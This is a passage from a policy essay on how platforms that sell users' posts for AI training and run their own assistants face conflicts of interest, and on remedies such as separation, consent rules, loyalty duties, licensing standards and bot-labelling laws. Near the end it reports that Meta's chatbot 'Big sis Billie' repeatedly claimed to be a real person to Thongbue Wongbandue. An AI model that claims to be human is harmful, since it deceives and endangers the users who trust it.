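Meta would have had a better defence, because the bill doesn't define a "line of business" and Meta could say that its assistant is a feature of WhatsApp, like the search box. Khan lists the boundary between a platform and the business its owner runs on it as an unresolved question. X could make the same argument about Grok.

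The bill also barely covers the supply of data. It defines a conflict by how an owner treats competing products on the platform itself, so refusing to sell posts to a competing AI developer that offers nothing on the platform might not count as one. The ban would cover Meta's AI work mainly because Meta AI appears on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

A House committee approved an amended version of the Ending Platform Monopolies Act on 24 June 2021, but the bill went no further (LegiScan, *US HB3825*). It lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2023 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ending Platform Monopolies Act*).

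Even a revived bill would be hard to apply to every platform in these cases. Khan would reserve separation for dominant intermediaries whose position is likely to last, because competition can restrain the others. WhatsApp probably meets that test in Europe. Reddit's case is less clear, since AI developers can train on other human writing, although few sources offer as much recent conversation.

### A neutral company for the data

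The EU tried a milder separation in its Data Governance Act of 2022. The Act regulates data intermediation services, such as marketplaces where firms offer each other their data. These services connect people or organisations that hold data with companies that want to use it.

Article 12 of the Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets strict conditions for these services:

- The provider must run the service through a separate company, which may not use the data for anything except passing it on to buyers.
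- The price may not depend on whether a customer also uses the provider's other services.
- Access must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, including on price.
- The provider must keep a log of its intermediation activity.
- A provider that serves individuals must act in their best interest, explain the planned uses before they consent, and let them withdraw consent.

The Act's preamble calls the first condition "structural separation", but it is only legal separation, because one owner can hold both companies.

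If these rules applied to Reddit, it would have to move its licensing into a separate company and that company would have to offer Anthropic the same fair terms as Google. That company could perhaps still refuse Anthropic over the alleged scraping, since the preamble lets providers exclude buyers that break the law or their terms. The log could help an auditor establish when each buyer took a post, one of the facts needed to check whether deletion works. Lena could also withdraw her consent.

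Reddit's parent company would still collect the profits from the licences and decide which crawlers to block, so it would have the same reason to block a crawler until the crawler's owner paid.

### Why social platforms fall outside it

The Act doesn't apply to Reddit's licences, partly because an intermediary must aim to create a commercial relationship between the people who supply data and the companies that use it. Lena has no such relationship with Google when Reddit sells access to her post.

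The definition in Article 2 also excludes services that only one data holder uses to make its own data available, which fairly describes Reddit's API. It excludes companies that collect data, add substantial value and license the result without connecting the two sides. Reddit could argue that it does this by supplying posts in a consistent format with votes attached.

Finally, the Act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content. Its preamble gives the example of online services that EU copyright law treats as sharing their users' works, a group that includes large social platforms. The users' copyright, which weakened X's case in the American courts, helps to keep platforms outside this European law. Meta's use of posts for its own models also falls outside it, because Meta isn't connecting anyone with an outside buyer.

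Individual payment can't settle disagreements over data that concerns several people. A data cooperative, one kind of intermediary in the Act, could help. Its members negotiate together over how companies use their data, and according to the preamble, it could look for solutions when they disagree. As members, Lena and her sister could settle whether posts about the family's hearing loss go to AI developers. But a cooperative has little bargaining power while Reddit can sell the same posts without its agreement.

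### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change the GDPR's rules on AI training. It would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It would also end the mandatory registration and label for data intermediaries. According to a Commission summary reproduced by the Cámara de España (2026), this would lower barriers to entering the market.

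The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a compromise draft from June, describes the existing rules as "overly stringent" for intermediaries to find a sustainable way to earn money. Under the draft, registration would be voluntary, and neutral companies could use it to stand out from others. Intermediaries would need functional separation, with some safeguards, instead of a separate company.

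The reform would do almost nothing about social platforms. The June draft still excludes services whose main purpose is passing on copyright-protected content. Even a platform that qualified could choose not to register, and the companies with the strongest conflicts of interest have the least reason to register.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the Omnibus, objects that the reform doesn't identify why the existing rules failed. It adds that most data sharing happens outside the Act's mechanisms. The platforms' licences are an example, since Reddit sells its posts without a neutral intermediary.

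The failure of the intermediaries is still a warning about separation, because a company that may pass data on but not build anything with it has few ways to make money. But most intermediaries had to persuade others to bring them data. A separate licensing company at Reddit would start with a huge archive and paying customers, so their failure does not show that it would fail too.

The Omnibus is not yet law. The Council of the EU has agreed its position, but talks on a final text can begin only after Parliament agrees its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament's negotiators may ask for more than the governments want. A draft report in June contained new rules on data intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). In a draft opinion, Parliament's legal affairs committee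 sought to preserve the neutrality of intermediaries and strengthen safeguards on secondary uses of data (JURI Committee, 2026).

*Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its negotiations after disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The Data Governance Act stays in force in the meantime.

### Data walls and equal treatment

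The Digital Markets Act lets the largest platforms keep all their businesses but restricts how they use them. It applies to "gatekeepers", which the European Commission designates mainly by their size and their importance as a route between businesses and customers. The designated services include Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Microsoft's LinkedIn. The Commission decided in October 2024 not to add X because it did not consider it an important gateway for businesses. Reddit falls short of the Act's financial thresholds.

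Article 5(2) bans combining data from separate services without consent, but the Cologne court did not think Meta's training had broken that ban. The article also requires consent before a gatekeeper uses personal data from one of its main services in another, separate service. Meta AI might count as such a service, but a court or the Commission would have to say so. Enforcement has been slow. The Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving users a proper choice over their data in advertising, but only in April 2025, more than a year after the duty took effect.

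Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that its business users generate on its service to compete with them. This could stop Meta from studying a small assistant's WhatsApp traffic to improve Meta AI. It doesn't protect Lena, because she isn't a business user and her posts are public.

A data wall between a platform and its AI team matters less for public posts than for information only the platform can see. Meta's AI team could read a user's public posts from outside the company, but only Meta can see which posts people lingered on, what they deleted, and which accounts look like bots. Keeping that information from the AI team would reduce Meta's advantage over other developers.

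Khan doubts that internal firewalls work. When Google bought ITA in 2011, it acquired software that supplied flight searches to competing travel sites. The US Justice Department allowed the purchase on condition that Google set up firewalls around those competitors' information. The public never learned whether the firewalls worked, and Google shut down the service's API about a year after the conditions expired. A platform that trains AI has even more reason to let information through a firewall, because almost any data may help its model.

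### AI assistants on Android

Article 6(7) of the Act requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to let other companies' products work with the same features as its own products, free of charge. In July 2026 the Commission applied this rule to AI. It found that competing assistants had only limited access to important functions of Google's Android system and ordered Google to give them equal access, according to the law firm Hausfeld. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures.

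The order addresses the conflict between running an AI and admitting others more directly than a data wall does, because a competitor can test the result. If Gemini, Google's assistant, can use a function that another assistant can't, the other company's engineers will notice from the outside, but they would need to see inside Google to check a data wall.

Google has more than a year to comply with the order, and many people may have settled on an assistant by then. The Commission said that Gemini is "uniquely placed" to become the leading AI on mobile devices. The duty also covers only operating systems and virtual assistants, not messaging services or social networks. That is partly why the Commission used general competition law to reopen WhatsApp, though Hausfeld thinks urgency may also explain the choice.

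The Digital Markets Act has no separate category for AI models. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, a category that might be broad enough to cover ChatGPT or Meta AI. In 2025, as part of a review of the Act, the Commission asked the public whether the rules could deal with AI. Adding a new kind of service to the list would require a legislative proposal, which Parliament and the member states' governments would have to pass.

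Requiring equal treatment also wouldn't stop a platform from selling posts. Reddit could charge every AI developer the same price and still block crawlers to make their owners pay. If the platform has its own AI, it would be paying itself, so an equal price is a real cost only for its competitors, as with the WhatsApp fee.

Guggenberger (2020), in *Essential Platforms*, proposes starting with a ban on discrimination and on platforms favouring their own products. Once platforms have had time to recover their investment, competition authorities would force them to make their services work with each other. Lena could then leave X and still read and answer the people she knows there. This could do more for users than a data wall, because they could more easily leave a platform that harms them. The Digital Markets Act requires only messaging services to work with each other, although it tells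 the Commission to consider extending the duty to social networks.

### Moving the guard outside

Separation could also begin with the policing role. The US Congress did something similar for company accounts in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited the other work auditors could do for the companies they audited. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An auditor that objected to the accounts risked losing both.

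The law barred auditors from selling several services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and management work. A committee of independent directors must now hire the auditor, and a new public board inspects audit firms. The company still keeps its own books, and the auditor only checks them.

A bot auditor could work in the same way. It would estimate from a random sample how many accounts are undisclosed bots, and run its own test bots to check the platform's detection. The platform would keep removing bots but would no longer be the only source of figures on how well it does so.

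Under Elon Musk's ownership, X restricts outside checks of this kind, but he wanted one when he was buying the company, then called Twitter. In 2022 he tried to withdraw from the purchase partly because he didn't believe Twitter's estimate that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it counted for advertising.

The auditor would need its own version of the consulting ban. Companies that sell AI detectors, such as GPTZero and Pangram, gain if AI-generated content looks widespread. A company that certified Reddit's bot figures and also sold Reddit bot removal would have an incentive to understate the problem, because it could lose Reddit as a customer after a bad report.

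Using an outside supplier can also bring back a conflict of interest. Reddit is considering World ID for its human checks. Sam Altman co-founded the company that develops World ID and is chief executive of OpenAI, which buys Reddit's posts. This overlap doesn't make the check unreliable, but an independence rule would have to cover who owns the checker as well as what else it sells.

Sarbanes-Oxley left one weakness in place, because companies still pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors had often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Counting bots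 is harder than measuring pollution, but a central fund and random checks would work for both.

An outside body that only measures bots leaves every decision with the platform. It makes false claims about bots riskier, but doesn't stop Meta from excluding other assistants from WhatsApp. To prevent that exclusion, the outside body would need power over which assistants are allowed in. It could apply the same safety test to Meta AI and every competing assistant, or hear appeals from companies that Meta shuts out. Even then, a platform could keep selling posts and using its assistant to answer questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

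### Objections and replies

Separating the roles could make spam and bots harder to detect. People who fight spam inside a platform see attacks as they happen and know which accounts share a device or a payment card. An outsider with a monthly sample would be slower to spot attacks. Limits on sharing data within the company could also keep useful warnings from the security team, and an auditor that published its methods would help bot operators avoid detection.

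This is a good reason to leave daily bot removal to the platform, but a weaker reason to leave measurement there, since the auditor can publish its results and keep its methods confidential. Existing laws also include security exceptions. The Data Governance Act lets intermediaries use activity data to detect fraud, and the Digital Markets Act lets a gatekeeper take necessary and proportionate steps to protect its system if it justifies them. A platform could misuse such exceptions, so the duty to give reasons is important.

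A platform that loses its AI business or its licences has less to spend on moderation and safety. The loss would be modest for Reddit, because advertising brings in most of its revenue. None of these rules forbids Reddit to sell posts, and a ban on exclusive licences might bring it more buyers. At X, combining the platform with an AI company did not guarantee careful moderation, as the scandal over Grok's pictures showed. The loss could matter for a small platform that depends on data sales, which is a reason to apply strict separation only to large ones.

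A platform could try to evade a separation rule by selling its AI business, keeping a 24% share, and signing a long contract that gives the buyer its posts first. The 2021 bill partly covered this by also banning a "beneficial interest", which included access to another company's sensitive information or influence over its strategy. But Jerrold Nadler, who chaired the committee handling the bill, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3825* (2021). Its main ban covered only businesses that the platform's owner would "own or control".

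The narrower wording would be easier for a court to apply, but it would allow more contracts. The broader wording might catch ordinary partnerships, such as Reddit's use of OpenAI's models. A rule aimed at harmful terms, such as exclusive access or a say over which competitors get access, would fit this problem better than a broad ban on influence.

Platforms pay for servers and security, and volunteers remove spam. If a law forced platforms to admit every AI developer, the developers could profit from that work without contributing. Meta made a similar argument when the Commission ordered free access to WhatsApp.

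The argument works against free access, but equal access need not be free. A platform could charge all developers by the same formula, based on how much they take, so that a start-up wouldn't need $60 million to begin. Regulators would have to stop the platform from setting the price so high that only its own AI could afford it, and the spring fee on WhatsApp shows how easily that can happen. They would then be supervising prices again, which Khan hoped separation would spare them.

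An outside auditor also faces a free-rider problem. If it publishes Reddit's bot rate, every AI developer can use the figure whether or not it helped pay for it, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. A small compulsory levy on platforms would avoid this. The EU already charges the largest platforms an annual fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act. A levy of 0.1% on Reddit's revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 would raise about $3 million, which should cover a small team of researchers and regular tests.

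## Rules that bind a platform while it keeps all three roles

A platform that no longer owned an AI developer could still sell Lena's posts without asking her. Some laws and proposals therefore leave the company intact and limit how it treats its users. They would make it ask users before using their posts for AI, bargain over the price of those posts, act in users' interests, or tell people which accounts are run by software.

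### Asking before using posts

In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that quietly changing their terms to train AI on users' data could be unfair or deceptive. Weiner's *FTC warns companies “quiet changing” their TOS because of AI* (2024) reports that the agency saw "a potential conflict of interest" between companies' privacy promises and their wish to feed users' data to their AI. The warning means a company that collected data under one set of promises cannot drop those promises unilaterally. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) says the company needs to give prominent notice or get consent.

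The agency enforced this idea long before AI training. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes the FTC's case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway had changed its privacy policy without telling customers so that it could share their data. It settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data out.

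The FTC's warning mainly helps people to whom a company has made a promise, and Reddit had made no obvious promise not to sell posts. X announced its October 2026 terms a month ahead, so they were not secret, but it is doubtful that people agree to a new use of their old posts just by logging in again. The warning also came late. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* points out that Google had updated its policy in July 2023, and X changed its own that year too.

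A bill in the US Senate would protect people even if the company had promised them nothing. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act on 21 July 2025. It would create a federal tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. According to PolicySoup's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), the tort would be using, selling or otherwise exploiting a person's "covered data" without express, prior consent. That data includes personally identifiable information, and according to Biometric Update's *Senators move to block unauthorized use of PII in AI models*, training AI on it would count as exploiting it.

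The bill also says what counts as consent. Congress.wiki's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) summarises the conditions:

- The person must clearly say yes in advance, without being tricked or forced.
- The company can't make people agree to more than the service reasonably needs.
- If the company shares the data, it must name each recipient.

X can show Lena's post to other people without training Grok on it, so it would have to ask her about training separately and let her keep her account if she refused. Reddit would have to name Google and OpenAI. This would change the situation that *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) describes, in which companies exploit the blurred line between privacy and copyright law by "buying" data through business deals. The bill would also cover a post in which Lena's sister identified her, though X would have trouble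 finding the people its users write about.

Under this bill, the user would make the choice and receive any damages. A user who agreed would still have no right to a share of the licence fee.

One objection to a consent rule is that it could strengthen the largest platforms. X can ask all its users about Grok the next time they log in, while an outside AI developer can ask them only through X, which would have little reason to help a competitor. Lawmakers could address this by requiring any platform that asks users for consent to train its own AI to offer them the same choice about other developers. Even without that requirement, people who don't want any company to train on their posts would be better off than they are now.

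The default setting matters as much as the question users are asked. If only one in ten of Meta's roughly 400 million European users ever changed the setting, Meta would get posts from about 40 million people under an opt-in rule and about 360 million under an opt-out rule, though users' views could be the same in both cases.

Companies can also weaken a choice after people have made it. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found at least two chatbot providers where clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer cancels a user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation. At another, people who agree to training also let the company keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. A consent law would have to forbid both practices for the platform's own assistant, since the platform can design the buttons.

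The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and it does not appear to have moved since. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. No later federal law appears to require consent for AI training. The states have passed more laws on chatbots than on training, and most of those concern disclosure.

### A duty of loyalty

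Lawmakers could bar a platform from using its users' data against them, instead of having it ask them about each use. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed this idea by comparing platforms with doctors and lawyers. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties over information because of their relationship with the person it came from. Patients can't easily check what a doctor does with their medical history, so they have to trust the doctor, and the law holds the doctor to a higher standard. Balkin argues that users depend on online services in a similar way.

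A platform would owe its users care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued in a 2020 essay, whose abstract appears in *Fiduciaries* (2020), that these duties must also "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data would have the same legal duties as the company that collected it. Lena can neither read nor enforce Reddit's licences, but Google would owe her these duties by law, whatever its contract with Reddit said.

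Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), but they note that lawmakers would still have to decide how strict to make it. The strictest version would protect users most but could make it very costly to collect data at scale. A court applying that version might find Reddit disloyal whenever it sold a post for its own profit. Under a mild version, Lena would have to show that somebody had used the post to harm her, for example by charging her more for hearing aids.

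Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against treating platforms as information fiduciaries in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that directors of a company such as Meta already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. Facebook also has little economic reason to put users first, because advertisers are its only paying customers. Patients must tell doctors private things to get treated, but people don't need to give Facebook a detailed profile to message friends. Khan and Pozen fear that lawmakers who rely on a duty of loyalty will neglect the market power behind many of the harms.

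Tuch (2020) answers the point about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Delaware, whose corporate law governs many large American companies, requires directors to pursue their aims within the law. Directors who knowingly breach the company's legal duties can be personally liable even if the breach made money. If a duty to users became law, directors would therefore have to obey it, as they do pollution rules. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, an essay in a Yale law journal, argues that Delaware law already contains such a duty. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, objects on his blog TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally. He says he wanted to borrow concepts from fiduciary law, not apply it directly.

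Tuch's answer removes the legal conflict, but a platform would still earn more by doing as little for its users as a court would accept. Tuch also concedes that supporters need to be more specific about what the duties cover. Balkin agrees with Khan and Pozen that loyalty cannot replace competition law. He proposes that platforms keep their legal immunity for what users post if they accept these duties, let other services connect to theirs, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms. Such inspections could supply evidence that users can't get for themselves.

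No legislature has adopted Balkin's model in full. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks attributes this to the loose relationship between platforms and their users. People hire a lawyer for a defined purpose and hand over a task, which they don't do when they join Facebook. Marks thinks AI systems marketed as advisers or therapists are much closer to the lawyer's role. If so, a duty of loyalty would fit Meta AI or Reddit Answers better than the feed around them.

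Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* recommends requiring companies that develop or run AI agents to act in the user's best interests within the task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. On 29 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act. According to Forkast, it would impose duties of care and loyalty that users can't sign away, and forbid agents to secretly favour a supplier or platform in return for kickbacks. The FTC would enforce it. A platform's own agent would presumably have the same duties as an outsider's.

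This narrower duty protects the person who asks the question but does little for the people whose posts supply the answer. If somebody asks a loyal assistant about cheap hearing aids, Lena's old post may be what that person needs, but the assistant's maker would owe Lena nothing, so the duty would give her neither a choice nor a payment. The company would decide what loyalty required, and a court or the FTC would step in only after a complaint.

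### Who bargains and who gets paid

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, is meant to let websites charge AI companies without negotiating hundreds of separate contracts. A site publishes its terms in a form that software can read, for example by linking to them from its robots.txt file. It can ask for credit, or for a fee each time a crawler visits or a model uses a page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and People Inc. were among its first backers, CJR reported, and by October 2025 no major AI company had committed to honouring it.

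An AI company can ignore RSL terms as easily as the rest of robots.txt, so a site still has to block crawlers or sue. But publishing a price might help in court. When Judge Engelmayer let Reddit's case against SerpApi proceed, one injury he found plausible was a lost licence fee, and a fee is easier to prove if the site had advertised it. A standard price would also help small AI developers, which could buy access without the lawyers that a contract like Google's requires.

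RSL is modelled on ASCAP and BMI, the organisations that collect royalties when American radio stations and bars play music. ASCAP and BMI have songwriters as members and pay them their share directly, so a music publisher can't keep all the money. RSL puts Reddit in the publisher's position but has no equivalent arrangement for the people who write the posts. Reddit sets the terms and receives any fee, although it holds only a non-exclusive licence to the posts.

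The UK has used competition law to give websites more control over how AI uses their content. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed a rule on Google's search business, which it had already designated as having "strategic market status". The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, covering AI Overviews and the Gemini assistant. After a consultation, the CMA extended the controls to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*.

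Under the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google may not rank a site lower for opting out. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and has three more months to build a control for single pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that, for models Google has already trained, removing content added before an opt-out was not considered feasible.

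Reddit could use this rule in its dispute with Google. Outside the UK, according to Google's documentation, it can use a "nosnippet" tag to stop a page from feeding directly into AI Overviews, but the page then also loses its text preview in ordinary results. In the UK, Reddit should be able to refuse that use and keep the preview and its place in the results. The CMA expects the controls to put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment.

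How much a site gains by refusing depends on what other sites do. If one recipe site withdraws, Google can write its AI summary from another, and the first site loses any visits the summary would have sent it. A site with rare content has more leverage, and Reddit's recent first-hand conversations are fairly rare.

The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* uses "publisher" for all parties that make content available on the web. Lena arguably does this when she posts on Reddit, but the controls apply to sites, directories and pages, which Reddit manages. A page usually holds comments by many people, so even a page-level control couldn't separate hers from the rest.

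The directory control is more promising, because each subreddit has its own directory in Reddit's web addresses. Reddit could let the moderators of a forum for patients consult their members and then decide whether Google's AI may summarise the forum. The rule doesn't require this, and for now Reddit makes the choice and receives any money that follows from it.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed a form of data union in 2018, in which organisations would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of members and pay them. A union could solve the problem that makes individual payment fail, at least in a small group. In the invented example of Lena and her sister, each sold cheaply because the other's sale had left her little privacy to protect. If they had to sell together, they would ask for more than the information was worth to the platform, and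 so would keep their privacy.

A union of Reddit users would have far less control. Reddit already has a licence to their old posts, so members could withhold only new posts and their unpaid work. Withholding work helped the strikers at Stack Overflow, but Reddit's moderators failed to change the API price in 2023. American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it lets employees bargain together over pay but is much stricter with independent sellers who agree on a price. Platforms can also refuse to negotiate. Congress could exempt data unions from antitrust law and require large platforms to negotiate with them.

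### Labelling bots

Platforms usually require outsiders to label their AI, but the EU's AI Act places a disclosure duty on the company that provides the AI, which can be the platform itself. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

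Under the guidelines, a provider can't rely on a sentence in its terms of service or a vague word such as "assistant" to give the notice. Companion chatbots will probably need to repeat the notice during a conversation. An AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for, which would apply to software that answers messages on Lena's behalf. Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model, which should include Meta AI and Grok.

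The Act doesn't require a platform to label other people's bots. According to the guidelines, a platform that only hosts AI content made by others has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve labels and help people recognise such content. If a marketer's bot praises a hearing aid on Reddit, the bot's provider has to make it disclose that it is an AI. Reddit's "App" label for useful bots goes beyond what Article 50 requires of a host.

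The rule also leaves gaps for undisclosed persuasion. Article 50(1) does not cover a marketer who has a chatbot draft a review and then posts it personally, because readers are not interacting directly with the AI. A separate duty to label AI-written text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that someone has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for.

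Systems built and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI's voice from a human's. A team repeating the Zurich experiment could argue that the exemption covers its bots, but research ethics rules and data protection law would still apply.

California's 2018 bot law makes it illegal to use a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The Zurich bots did neither, and the law also "does not impose a duty on service providers of online platforms" (California Legislature, *California Business and Professions Code § 17942* (2018)). Lawmakers tried to widen it with *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have deleted that exemption and required almost any bot that could pass for a human to identify itself and answer truthfully when asked. The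 bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

Other states require disclosure mainly in commerce. In Maine, a business must disclose a bot that may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, even without proof that it misled anyone, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). New Jersey's law covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate.

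The laws on companion chatbots are more relevant to a platform's own AI. Twelve states have passed such laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI.

| Law | Who must disclose | Does it cover the platform's own AI? | Must the platform label outsiders' bots? |
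|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The AI system's provider | Yes | No |
| California's 2018 bot law | Whoever uses a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | Only in those cases | No |
| Twelve companion chatbot laws | The chatbot's provider | Yes, if it counts as a companion | No |

*Stealing Hearts & Data* (Browning, 2026) recounts how an AI notice did not protect Thongbue Wongbandue from Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie", which repeatedly claimed to be real. Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires providers to stop chatbots from telling any user that they are human. Several other states forbid the claim only when the user is a minor. New Jersey, where Wongbandue lived, is not among the twelve states.

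California has gone furthest in giving platforms a duty over content that others make. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May Be Amended* (2025) describes AB 853, which the governor signed soon after. It requires social platforms with at least two million monthly users to preserve and disclose certain data about where content came from. The duty starts in 2027 and covers images, video and audio, but not comments written by software.

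Some state AI laws may not survive federal challenge. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's legislators, calling their AI transparency bill "unfixable".

The most obvious objection to labelling laws is that only honest companies will comply. Article 50 and the state bot laws don't require platforms to look for deceptive bots, so finding them depends on the platform's own effort or on other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act. Labelling laws still matter for the AI that platforms build, because its provider is known and can pay a fine.

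Outsiders can also check compliance there without access to company records. The European Commission expects a chatbot to say it is an AI whenever someone asks. Researchers could ask a few hundred of Meta's AI characters whether they are human, early in a chat and again after an hour of flirtatious or distressed conversation, and publish how many said yes.
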